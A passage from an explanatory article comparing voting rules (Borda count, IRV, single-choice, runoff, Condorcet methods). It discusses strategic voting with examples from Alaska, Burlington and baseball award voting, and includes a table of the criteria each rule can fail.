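*An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations* acknowledges this potential flaw but argues that strategic voting would have little effect on some tests, including whether a rule rejects a candidate with a majority of first preferences. One of its own examples suggests otherwise. In 2022, Sarah Vance, a Republican, won Alaska's House District 6 with 4,960 of 9,519 first preferences (52 percent), but two versions of the Borda count would have elected Louis Flora, an independent.

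One of those versions of the Borda count gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, and divides any remaining points equally among the candidates left off. The 3,907 people who listed only Vance each gave Flora 1.5 points, and Flora finishes 92.5 points ahead of Vance. If 186 of them had ranked the third candidate, Ginger Bryant, second and Flora last, each would have given Flora only one point, and Vance would have won. Vance's campaign would have had a strong reason to ask its voters to do this, and Flora's campaign could have asked the same of the 1,708 people who listed only Flora. The recorded ballots therefore can't show who would have won a real Borda election.

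Little of this research uses votes cast under a points system. Calia and colleagues studied 77 baseball awards, for which sportswriters rank players under a modified Borda count. In 2016, Justin Verlander lost one award to Rick Porcello despite getting six more first-place votes. Two of the 30 voters left Verlander off their five-place ballots. Calia and colleagues speculate that some voters deliberately ranked him low or left him off to help Porcello, but they found no evidence of it.

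Reusing ranked ballots to simulate single-choice voting probably exaggerates its failures. Calia and colleagues counted each voter's first choice as their single vote, but some voters would have picked a stronger candidate if they could choose only one. Parties would also have tried harder to keep similar candidates off the ballot. Some of the 29 spoilers would therefore disappear, but only because voters had fewer choices or gave up their favorites.

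For Condorcet methods, the bias could go either way. Centrists who stay out of IRV races might run if they no longer feared a center squeeze, and IRV and Condorcet methods would then disagree more often. But Condorcet methods give voters a reason to bury a rival, which could create cycles that the recorded ballots don't contain.

### What each rule gives up

The table shows which problems are possible under each rule. The Borda column assumes complete ballots.

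| Possible problem | Single-choice | Two-round runoff | IRV | Borda | Condorcet methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects a candidate with a first-preference majority | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Rejects the Condorcet winner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Elects someone who loses every head-to-head | Yes | No | No | No | Some |
| Extra support makes the winner lose | No | Yes | Yes | No | Some |
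| Voters can gain by staying home | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ranking a lower choice can hurt a higher one | No rankings | No rankings | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adding a clone can make a different party win | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Some |

Single-choice voting and IRV each have three problems in the table, but the problems aren't equally common. In recorded ballots, single-choice voting fails to elect the Condorcet winner several times as often as IRV does, while IRV's monotonicity and no-show failures are rare. The Borda count avoids monotonicity and no-show failures, but *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations* finds that it is more prone than IRV to letting voters gain by compromising or by ranking fewer candidates.

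Condorcet methods have no-show failures too. The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with four or more candidates and enough voters, every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner has elections in which some voters would do better by staying home. Condorcet methods also lack IRV's guarantee that ranking a lower choice never hurts a higher one. They can therefore reward voters for ranking their favorite's rival lower than they honestly would, which IRV does not.

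A Condorcet method can also elect the candidate with the fewest first preferences. In a three-candidate election with a Condorcet winner, this happens whenever the method disagrees with IRV, because a Condorcet winner who placed first or second on first preferences would reach IRV's final round and win it. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* questions whether voters would often accept such a winner, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a winner who trails early on first preferences may face doubts about legitimacy. In Burlington, people complained that IRV had robbed Wright, the first-round leader, by electing the candidate in second place. A Condorcet method would have elected Montroll, who was third.
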